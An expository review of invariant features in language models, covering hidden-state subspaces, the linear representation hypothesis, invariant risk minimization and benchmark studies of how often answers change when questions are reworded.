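# Invariant features in language models as a tool for transparency, robustness testing and failure detection

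## Invariant features and what they are hoped to diagnose

An invariant feature of a language model is a part of the model's internal state that stays nearly fixed when someone rewords a sentence but changes when the sentence's meaning changes. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) illustrates the idea with the question "What is the official language of France?" The rewording "Which language holds official status in France?" has the same answer. "What is the national currency of France?" shares more words with the original but asks for something else. A model that handles meaning should have something in its internal state that is similar for the first two questions and different for the third. Researchers hope that finding such features would make models easier to understand, provide a way to measure how steady their answers are, and help catch wrong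 answers.

### Hidden states and how to measure them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It does this in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a vector, or list of numbers, that the next layer revises. In most of the nine models that Dasgupta and colleagues studied, this vector has 4,096 entries. They use the hidden state of the last token because that token can draw on all the text before it and leads directly to the next prediction.

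A hidden state is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is one axis through that space, and moving along it usually changes many entries of the vector at once. A few directions together span a subspace, as two crossing lines span a plane. The projection of a hidden state is the part of it that lies in a given subspace, like the shadow an object casts on a table. If the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular directions of length one, the projection of a hidden state h is UUᵀh and the remainder is h − UUᵀh. Dasgupta and colleagues usually set k to 32, choose the directions by an eigenvalue method described in a later section, and call the remainder the nuisance component.

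A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, such as whether a question asks about a language. The simplest probes consist of a single direction and a cut-off point along it. Probes are often scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), for example, reports AUROC for a readout of correctness from hidden states, over five wordings of a question and a negated version of it.

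A high AUROC shows that hidden states carry a piece of information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers also alter hidden states and measure how the predictions change, often by KL divergence. KL divergence compares two probability distributions p and q by summing p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, and it is 0 when the distributions are identical. Suppose a model gives "French" a probability of 0.9 and all other tokens combined 0.1. An alteration that lowers the 0.9 to 0.88 gives a divergence of about 0.002, while one that lowers it to 0.5 gives about 0.37.

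### The two conditions

Let h(x) be the hidden state that a sentence x produces at some layer. Let x₁ and x₂ be two wordings of one question, and x₃ a question with a different meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues require that h(x₁) ≈ h(x₂) and that h(x₁) ≉ h(x₃). The first condition is not enough on its own, because a feature that equals zero for every sentence is stable under rewording but carries no information. Dasgupta and colleagues call this trivial collapse. A feature that assigned a separate code to each exact string of words would distinguish all meanings but fail the first condition.

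Whole hidden states meet the first condition only loosely, because they also encode syntax and style, so in practice the definition applies to their projection onto a subspace. If a rewording adds a vector v to h, and v is perpendicular to the subspace, then h + v and h have the same projection. Real hidden states never fit this exactly, but one can look for directions with a high ratio of movement when the meaning changes to movement under rewording.

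Invariance also has meaning only relative to a stated set of changes, because a model may be invariant to some changes and not to others, as *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) notes. Here the set consists of meaning-preserving variants, and somebody has to decide which variants belong in it. "Bob is shorter than Alice" plainly means the same as "Alice is taller than Bob", but whether "I saw the man with a telescope" means the same as "I saw the man who was holding a telescope" depends on who reads it. Dasgupta and colleagues use both pairs to illustrate a stress test that includes borderline cases.

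### Under-invariance and over-invariance

There are two kinds of failure, one for each condition. In under-invariance, two wordings of the same content lead to different results. For example, a model might answer "French" to the original question about France and "French and Breton" to the rewording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) writes the requirement as f(x) = f(T(x)), where f is the model and T is a rewording that keeps the meaning, and reports that models often violate it. The answer to the original wording was graded differently from the majority answer across rewordings on up to 23% of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. Average accuracy typically changed by five points or less, because gains and losses largely cancelled out. As a possible cause, the paper suggests that equivalent questions may land in different regions of the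 space of hidden states, but it does not test this.

Over-invariance is the reverse, when the content changes but the result does not. For example, a model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" may still answer "Madrid". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on negated questions. When the models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated version in 37–71% of cases. The rate was about 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem is not limited to small or old models.

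A model's hidden state can respond to a "not" even when its answer wrongly stays the same. Yoon and colleagues found that when models changed their answers appropriately, negation shifted the last token's hidden state in much the same direction across questions. They attribute the failures to a correction that was too weak to overturn a well-supported original answer. Any description of a diagnostic tool therefore has to specify whether the tool measures the change in the hidden state or the change in the answer.

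The pairing of these failures comes from work on images. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that image networks are both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too invariant to relevant ones. In standard datasets of digits and photographs, they could change the class-defining content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018) described a language version of this excessive invariance, called "insensitivity". A model that classifies how two sentences relate gives an altered pair the same label as the original because the two pairs look alike.

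Training a model to ignore irrelevant changes can make it more likely to miss relevant ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that image classifiers trained to withstand small irrelevant changes were more likely than classifiers without this training to miss changes that alter the true label. If language models behave the same way, a test made up only of paraphrases could give a model a higher score for becoming less sensitive to meaning.

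### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to build or test a model or tool and the inputs it later receives. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) sorts more than 400 papers on generalisation and treats domains, languages and robustness to misleading cues separately. For invariant features, four kinds of shift are worth distinguishing.

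The mildest shift is in wording, where people phrase the question about France in ways that nobody has tried before. A shift in topic or domain is larger, as when someone uses questions about France to find a subspace and then applies it to questions about sourdough bread. In a shift of language, the question is in French or Swahili.

The fourth kind, and the easiest to overlook, is a change in the link between a cue and the correct answer. In the examples that Dasgupta and colleagues print for the France question, every rewording contains the word "language" and none of the questions with a changed meaning does. A direction that merely tracked that word would look invariant on these examples, because its value would stay the same across the rewordings and change for the questions about the currency, the capital and the official flower. It would fail on "What do French courts and ministries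 speak?", which lacks the word, and on "What is the most popular programming language in France?", which has it. Nothing suggests that the directions in the paper work like this, and each full set of sentences is larger than the printed sample. But paired sentences can't rule it out unless they are written so that the cue and the meaning vary separately.

All four can be cases of what statisticians call covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) groups adversarial rewording, change of domain and dataset bias under this term. The shared label can mislead, because success on new wordings is weak evidence of success on new topics, and even weaker evidence of success on new languages.

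### The hoped-for uses and the status of the claim

In the broader-impacts appendix of their paper, Dasgupta and colleagues write that their invariant-feature framework "may support better diagnostic tools" for understanding model behaviour, detecting failures and evaluating robustness under distribution shift. They also mention robustness evaluation as a possible application in the introduction. They test none of these uses. Their experiments examine the geometry of hidden states, the effect of swapping parts of them, and model attribution (identifying which model produced a given internal state).

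The paper's only check on material from outside its own dataset also concerns attribution. On 200 real web search queries, projections onto the invariant subspace separated the nine models better than random projections did, but the check did not grade any answers. The paper also acknowledges that its sentences are synthetic and that natural, multilingual and long-context inputs still need systematic evaluation. The diagnostic claim is therefore a conjecture, which raises the question of what evidence would support each part of it.

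For transparency, a person should be able to say what a direction stands for and correctly predict how the model's output will change when the hidden state moves along it. Finding a subspace is not enough. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) point out in *Invariant Atoms* that infinitely many rotated sets of axes span the same subspace, so the subspace alone does not identify which axes, if any, correspond to meanings a person could name. In follow-up work, they look for a preferred set of axes.

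A robustness measure has to meet a standard from psychology called parallel-forms reliability, which requires two versions of a test that differ only on the surface to give the same result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats changes of answer under surface edits as failures of this standard. A score computed from hidden states would need to track how often a model's answers change, on wordings and topics not used to build the score. It would also need to penalize over-invariance, or a model that gave the same answer to everything would score best. And it should offer something that direct testing does not. Dasgupta and colleagues fit each subspace to a single question, using ten rewordings and ten versions with a changed meaning, but anyone who has ten rewordings can run them and compare the answers.

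Failure detection is the most demanding use, because a model can give consistent answers that are wrong, such as naming the wrong official language for a country under every wording of the question. To count as a detector, an internal signal would have to rank wrong answers above right ones on new questions, with an AUROC clearly above 0.5 and above the AUROC obtained from the model's own answer probabilities. Predicting individual errors in this way is a separate line of research. Its results also have to hold after conditions shift, because ordinary testing is most likely to find failures that occur under familiar conditions.

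Several kinds of work provide evidence on these uses. Theory can predict when stable directions should exist and when they should help. Behavioural tests measure how often answers change but cannot locate the cause. Measurements of geometry and sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features) show what is stable inside a model, while interventions test whether the model relies on it. Transfer tests show whether a direction found on one set of inputs still works on another. Only error prediction tests failure detection directly.

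## Theory: why stable directions might exist and when they should help

A trained model might not have any invariant features. It could encode "this question is about France's official language" along quite different directions depending on the wording. Researchers have given reasons to expect stable directions, based on how models seem to represent concepts and how their parts exchange information. Even if stable directions exist, they may not help when conditions change, and most of the theory on whether they would comes from statistics and image recognition.

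### Directions for concepts

According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Park, Choe and Veitch made the hypothesis precise in 2023 using counterfactual pairs, which differ in only one concept. For gender, "king" and "queen" are one such pair, and "uncle" and "aunt" are another. A model has an output vector γ(y) for each token y, and it scores y as the next token after a text x by taking the dot product of γ(y) and the text's final hidden state λ(x). If the hypothesis holds for gender, γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(aunt) − γ(uncle) point in the same direction, which represents the concept.

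*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Park and colleagues unified several meanings of "linear", including that all the pairs for a concept lie in a shared subspace and that a linear probe can measure the concept. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) adds the link to steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its hidden state. The unification depends on the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as gender and the choice between English and French.

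Ordinary angles are unsuitable here because a model's predictions do not determine them, which follows from the algebra in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose we replace every output vector γ(y) with A(γ(y) − γ₀) and every final hidden state λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A is any invertible matrix and γ₀ is any fixed vector. For a given text, all token scores change by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but the angles between vectors can change completely. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. This matters for invariant subspaces because Dasgupta and colleagues use ordinary angles to split a hidden state into a projection and a perpendicular remainder. At the final layer, another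 choice of A could give a different nuisance component without changing any prediction.

If wording and meaning behaved like two independent concepts, the hypothesis would predict that rewording moves the hidden state perpendicular to the directions that carry meaning, which is what Dasgupta and colleagues look for. But *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the formal version of the hypothesis applies only to two-valued concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. Truthfulness has no such pairs, and one pair can fit several concepts. The choice between asking for a country's language and asking for its currency is not two-valued either, since one could also ask for its capital or flower.

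### A theorem about linear readouts

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture of language models makes stable subspaces necessary. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the hidden state. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another by multiplying hidden states by a fixed matrix. The final step multiplies the last hidden state by another fixed matrix to get a score for each possible next token. Saurez and colleagues call these multiplications linear interfaces.

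Their Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem is about features that a model can pass through such an interface. A feature f gives each context c a value, such as the country that a phrase refers to. The theorem requires different contexts to share a value, as "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" do. It also requires one fixed weighted sum of the interface's outputs to give the feature's value, expressed as a number, in every context. Formally, there must be a fixed vector φ such that φᵀWh(c) = g(f(c)) for every c, where W is the interface's matrix, h(c) is the hidden state and g turns values into numbers.

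The proof is short:

- Set w = Wᵀφ, so that the requirement becomes w·h(c) = g(f(c)).
- If two contexts have the same value, then w·(h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0, and their hidden states differ only in directions perpendicular to w.
- Split each hidden state into a part that matters for f and a remainder perpendicular to w. The parts that matter span a subspace, which depends on the feature and the model's weights but not on any individual context.

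The last step shows that "context-invariant" in the theorem means that the same subspace serves all contexts. This is weaker than the invariance that Dasgupta and colleagues define. Saurez and colleagues then write the hidden state as h(c) = α(c)d + η(c), where d is the feature's direction, η(c) is perpendicular to d, and the amount α(c) may vary. If two wordings of a question have amounts of 5 and 1, the direction still counts as invariant even though the projection differs greatly. This formula relaxes the theorem's premise, because the equation in that premise, taken literally, does not allow the amount to vary.

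The requirement that one fixed readout work in every context is open to criticism because it already contains most of the conclusion. If a fixed w gives the right value in every context, the projection onto w is stable by definition. Whether real meanings satisfy this requirement remains an open question.

The theorem allows for features that need more than one direction. Transformers that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, often arrange the numbers in a circle. Projecting the circle onto a line makes points from opposite sides overlap, so recovering the circle takes at least two dimensions. The circle is a counterexample to the idea that every concept has one direction, but it still fits in a small subspace. Saurez and colleagues argue that a feature with K values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, which guarantees a single direction only when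 K is 2. They leave open when features with more values reduce to a single direction.

Features that the model does not read linearly are a more serious problem. An attention head decides which tokens to draw on by multiplying hidden states with one another, and Saurez and colleagues concede that features used in this way may not be invariant. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some training runs the circle appeared anyway, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. A model can therefore make good use of information that no linear probe finds. A later section covers truth probes that fail on negated statements, possibly because there is similarly no single readout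 that works in all contexts.

Saurez and colleagues also tested a prediction they derive from the theorem, that the name of a class supplies its direction. They took an attention head's output for each class name, such as "France", and subtracted the average over all the names. They then assigned each phrase, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", to the class with the largest projection. The eight tasks covered animals, countries, emotions, authors, cartoon characters, languages, fruits and companies, with four to six classes each.

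In Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 89% for languages, 84% for animals and 83% for countries. It was 52% for emotions, where guessing would give about 17%. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B had broadly similar results. In GPT-2 Small, a much weaker model from 2019, the method worked well only for languages (88%) and was no better than guessing for emotions (17%).

The phrases express a class without naming it, so the good results suggest that some directions remain stable under large changes in wording. However, each figure comes from the best single attention head, and picking the best of many heads makes the method look better than it is. A simpler method is to pick the class name that the model gives the highest probability after the phrase, and in Llama 3 8B this beat the projections on five of the eight tasks. This weakens the case for using the projections in diagnosis, where an internal measure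 has to provide information that direct testing does not.

### Different prompts, different hidden states

There is also a theoretical limit on how invariant a model can be. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different last-token hidden states.

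The proof treats the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have probability zero of landing in it. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that after any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, the weights are still almost surely outside this set.

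The result assumes smooth components and random starting weights. One can build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical input vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same hidden state in any model or layer they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between hidden states was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that the property holds only for inputs made of real tokens, and that the same architectures lose information when given arbitrary input vectors.

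If the theorem holds, two wordings never produce exactly the same hidden state, so only a projection of the state can be exactly invariant. Such a projection is easy to find for a fixed sample. A question and ten rewordings of it give at most ten independent differences between hidden states, which leaves at least 4,086 dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional space perpendicular to all of them. Projecting onto any direction within those 4,086 dimensions gives exactly the same value for all eleven wordings, and for nearly all such directions the value changes at least a little when the meaning does. Meeting both conditions on the sentences used to find a direction is therefore very weak evidence that it is stable, which can only be tested on new rewordings.

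Injectivity means that the word "not" leaves some trace in the final hidden state even when a model answers "Madrid" to both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" This helps with diagnosis. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. But the theorem guarantees only that the distance between the two hidden states is above zero. The difference may be tiny, hard to read, or irrelevant to the model's answer.

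### Information that a network keeps but ignores

Jacobsen and colleagues showed that an image classifier can keep all the information in an image but ignore much of it when classifying. They built an invertible network, which allows an image to be reconstructed from the network's final vector. To classify photographs, the network uses 1,000 entries of this vector, one per class, and ignores the rest. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the 1,000 class entries from one image with the remaining entries from another and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. It looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network was almost as accurate as VGG19, a widely used network, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, compared with 28.7% for VGG19.

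Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for making the class entries informative about the label. Once a few features predict the training labels well, using the others barely lowers the loss. To fix this, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored entries, while training the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes everything relevant to the label into the entries that the network uses.

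The repeated answers to negated questions that Yoon and colleagues found (see the previous section) are a 2026 counterpart in language models. Different prompts have different hidden states, so these states must retain some trace of the "not". The failures must therefore come from how strongly the model represents the "not" and how it uses it.

The image work also suggests a check for invariant subspaces. If the nuisance component contains only wording, a probe trained on it should not be able to distinguish questions with different meanings. If the probe succeeds, the invariant subspace leaves out part of the meaning, and a tool that monitors only that subspace could miss changes in that part. If the probe fails, the result is less conclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one would find.

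### Why invariance might help under shift

The main argument for invariance under distribution shift comes from the study of cause and effect. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) introduced invariant causal prediction, which uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries. Its central assumption is that the direct causes of an outcome produce it in the same way everywhere, while other relationships may vary (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*). A predictor that relies only on those causes should therefore keep working in a new environment. To find one, the method looks for a relationship that stays constant across the environments in the data.

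*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to neural networks, whose inputs, such as pixels, often have no obvious causal role. Its method, IRM, learns a representation Φ(x) of the input such that the same classifier on top of it is the best one in every training environment. For common loss functions, this requires E[Y | Φ(x) = z], the average label among inputs with representation z, to be the same in each environment. IRM also minimizes prediction error, because a representation that carries no information about the input can be invariant too, much like the trivial collapse that Dasgupta and colleagues warn about.

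Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the method with coloured digits. The task is to distinguish the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong on purpose, so a digit's shape matches its label only 75% of the time. Each image is also red or green, and the link between colour and label differs between the sets of images:

| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
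|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% correct | 90% correct | 10% correct |
| Follow the shape | 75% correct | 75% correct | 75% correct |

Ordinary training pools the two training sets, where colour is right 85% of the time on average. When the two cues disagree, colour is right more often than shape. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 21% of the training images, while the opposite is true in 0.15 × 0.75 ≈ 11%. A network that minimizes training error will therefore follow colour and fail on the test set. The only sign of this problem in the training data is that colour is right 80% of the time in one set and 90% in the other. This means that no single confidence in colour is best for both sets, while 75% confidence in shape is correct in both.

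In the experiment, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. IRM reached 70.8% on the training sets and 66.9% on the test set. A network given only grey versions of the images, which could not use colour, reached 73.0% on the test set.

### Later criticism and tests

IRM is much less reliable than this result suggested. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied a simple model in which some features are stable and others vary between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor only if the training environments outnumber the dimensions of the varying features, and there could be very many dimensions. In the nonlinear case, they constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal predictor on training data, but its accuracy falls to almost zero when the misleading correlations reverse.

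Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and changed how often each matched the label. Shape matched it 90% of the time, while colour matched it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments but 10% at test. The practical version of IRM had a test loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for a predictor that used only shape. This version checks only whether multiplying the predictor's output by a constant would reduce the error, which is a much weaker condition than the one in IRM's definition. The paper also shows that invariance across a few environments does not, in general, identify the features that are invariant across all environments.

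In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had also co-authored the IRM paper, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. They found that ordinary training, when carefully set up, did as well as or better than the specialized methods. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports results on five of those datasets, with ordinary training averaging 63.3% and IRM 61.6%.

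Even on the coloured digits, the evidence for IRM is weaker than it first was. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 21.1% accuracy for ordinary training and 21.5% for IRM when the colours reverse, far below IRM's original 66.9%. Differences in how researchers choose training settings may explain part of the gap, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that inconsistent tuning can make one method look better than another. The 2022 paper's own method reached 59.9%. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) reports that its variants of IRM were the most accurate of the methods it compared on a version with ten digits and three colours. Overall, the theory gives a good reason to want invariant features, but the usual ways of finding them often fail.

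### Why paraphrase invariance is not enough

Paraphrase invariance would not bring the benefits of IRM, even if IRM worked perfectly, because a feature can be invariant to paraphrase without being invariant in the sense IRM requires. Dasgupta and colleagues want a feature's value to stay the same when the wording changes. IRM requires the relationship between a feature and the right answer to stay the same when the environment changes.

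Suppose a model reads admission notes and estimates whether a patient has pneumonia. At the hospital that supplied the training data, most patients in ward 6 have pneumonia. "The patient was admitted to ward 6" and "They took her to ward 6" mean the same thing, but "The patient was admitted to ward 4" means something else. A direction that encodes the ward number therefore meets both of Dasgupta and colleagues' conditions. At another hospital, where ward 6 is for broken bones, the same direction would point to the wrong diagnosis. The ward number is a misleading cue like the colour of the digits, but unlike the colour, it is part of the meaning.

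Detecting that the ward is a misleading cue requires data in which the link between ward and diagnosis varies, such as notes from several hospitals. Adding paraphrases would not provide this variation, because rewording a note changes neither the ward nor the diagnosis. If 90% of the ward 6 patients in the training data have pneumonia, the figure will still be 90% after adding ten rewordings of every note.

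Paraphrase invariance should help most when only the wording changes, which is the mildest kind of shift. Even then, the new wordings have to resemble those used to find the subspace. If those were all polite, correctly spelled English questions, they don't show how the projection will behave on slang, typing errors or French.

A stable projection also does not guarantee a stable answer. A classifier that used only the projection would give the same result whenever the projection was unchanged, but the language model uses the whole hidden state, including the nuisance component. A rewording can therefore change the model's answer while the projection stays fixed.

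## Behavioural tests: how much answers change with wording

Researchers can measure, without looking inside a model, how often rewording a question changes the model's answer. They take questions with known answers, usually from an existing benchmark, and have a language model reword each one several times. They discard rewordings that changed the meaning, then give the model under test every remaining wording and compare its answers.

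### Scoring the answers

Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all questions and wordings. Worst-wording accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly under every wording. Agreement is the chance that two independently drawn wordings of a question produce the same result. If a share pₐ of the wordings produces result a, agreement on that question is the sum of pₐ² over all results.

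Suppose each question has five wordings, and a model answers 90% of all wordings correctly. If its errors are independent, it answers all five wordings correctly for about 59% of questions (0.9⁵). If it gets either all five wordings of a question right or all five wrong, that share is 90%.

| Measure | Independent errors | Errors always on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
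| All five wordings correct | 59% | 90% |
| Two wordings graded alike | 82% | 100% |
| At least one of five correct | over 99.9% | 90% |

An ordinary benchmark score can't distinguish the two cases. On 1,000 questions, the score of the model with independent errors would typically vary by only about one percentage point between wordings, because its gains and losses cancel out.

Worst-wording accuracy also depends on the number of wordings. With ten instead of five, the 59% would fall to 35%, so figures from different studies are often not comparable. Training can also target worst-wording accuracy, as in *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025), which a later section covers.

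Some tests use only questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), for example, counts how many of these the model gets wrong under at least one of five rewordings. This design misses questions that the model gets right only after rewording. The model with independent errors would fail this test on 41% of questions, even though rewording does not lower its average accuracy.

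### Results on individual questions

Real models fall between the two extremes. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on samples from four benchmarks, with about eight rewordings per question on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their results for GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Original wording | Average over wordings | Every wording correct | At least one correct |
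|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 88.1% | 96.5% |

On TruthfulQA, the average score is within three points of the original, but the model was right under every wording on only 58.5% of questions. If its errors under different wordings were independent, that figure would have fallen to 54% with just two wordings, so many of the errors must recur on the same questions. Even so, on roughly a quarter of the questions the model was right under some wordings and wrong under others.

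Larger models were generally more consistent. Letting a model reason at length before answering also made its answers more consistent on average, but not on every benchmark. With reasoning, the share of questions on which Qwen 3 8B's original answer and majority answer got different grades fell from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA but rose from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA.

The largest study of this kind is *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025). It tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five rewordings. On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also became less accurate, though their ranking hardly changed. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did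 worse on the reworded questions and one did better.

Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models the more accurate ones were less consistent (−0.51). Several of the weakest models had almost identical accuracies of 22–27% on every benchmark. A model that always chose the same option number would get similar scores, and it would be perfectly consistent even though its answers were useless. In the results of Faghih and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B similarly looked very stable on SimpleQA because it declined to answer about 97% of the questions.

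Newer commercial models are still sensitive to wording, though to very different degrees. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, compared several ways of altering a question on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each type of alteration, they measured the drop in accuracy under its most harmful version:

| Model | Rewording | Typos and other word-level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 points | 6.5 points |
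| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 5.7 points | 9.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 points | 7.5 points |

Romanou and colleagues suggest that rewording may have harmed performance less because a language model wrote the rewordings. It may have put the questions into standard phrasing that other models handle more easily. If so, tests of this kind underestimate how much models' answers vary with the wordings people actually use.

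Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in correctness comes from changes to the prompt. If a model is right on a share p of the versions of a question, its results on that question have a variance of p(1 − p). The brittleness score is the average of this variance over all questions, divided by the total variance. In the example with 90% accuracy, the score would be 100% for independent errors and 0% for errors that always fall on the same questions. Over all types of alteration, the score was above 25% for the two commercial models and around 50% for most of the open ones.

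Specialized systems show the same contrast between averages and individual answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images of diseased tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8–23% of the answers. A doctor using such a system could get a different diagnosis by phrasing the question differently.

Many recent papers include a small rewording check that is too weak to measure how much answers change. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models misuse stored information about users, reworded 50 samples and found that GPT-5.2's rate of sycophantic failures stayed at 52%, but different samples may have failed each time. In *Magenta* (2026), the model K2-Horizon-375B's score on the 30 problems of the AIME 2026 mathematics competition fell from 90.0% to 86.7% after rewording, a difference of one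 problem.

### How much is due to scoring?

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and ignores what it writes. Other methods search the response for an answer in a fixed format. If a prompt leads a model to write "Paris" and the method accepts only "B", it counts a correct answer as wrong.

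In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) used seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates to test how the scoring method affects measured sensitivity to wording. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. With probability-based scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

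On mathematics questions, where the rules recognized equivalent expressions, rule-based scoring gave results about as stable as the language-model judge's. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording is an artefact of evaluation.

This is strong evidence about large swings in average accuracy. It is also a reason to treat the figures from Lunardi and colleagues with caution, because they took the model's most probable next token as its answer. But the standard deviation of average accuracy is a poor measure of consistency on individual questions, where the study's own data are less reassuring. Human annotators graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The grade was the same under every template for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues present the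 overall rate as high, but the grade still changed at least once for 27% of questions. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, it changed for 14% of the sampled questions even though average accuracy barely changed.

Faghih and colleagues avoided rigid matching and still found that answers changed frequently with wording. They used four language models to grade factual answers, required at least three to agree, and counted equivalent numbers as the same answer in mathematics. Better scoring therefore seems to remove most of the swings in average accuracy but far fewer of the changes on individual questions.

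A language model that replaces fixed rules as the judge may itself be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), written partly in response to Hua and colleagues, tested 25 judge models on 880 items, each under two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The study also repeated each instruction unchanged, to measure how often a judge's answer changes even when the wording stays the same.

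With this noise subtracted, rewording lowered agreement by 18 points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, by 6 points when they judged whether a statement was true, and by 3–5 points when they chose between two texts. When the study allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the effects on coherence ratings and truth judgments clearly exceeded its 2-point threshold. Grading answers as right or wrong is therefore fairly, but not perfectly, stable.

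The wording of the reference answer can also affect grades. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) reworded the reference answers while keeping the graded answers fixed, and 12–18% of individual grades changed, again with little effect on the average.

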